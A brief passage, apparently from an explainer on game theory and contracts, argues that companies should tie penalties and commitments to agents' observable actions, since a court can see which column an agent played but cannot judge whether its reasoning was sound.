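Penalties and commitments both require someone who can see what the agents did and enforce the terms. A court could establish which column E played, but it would have as much trouble as A telling whether E had reasoned well. The companies should therefore base their contract on the agents' actions rather than their rationality.
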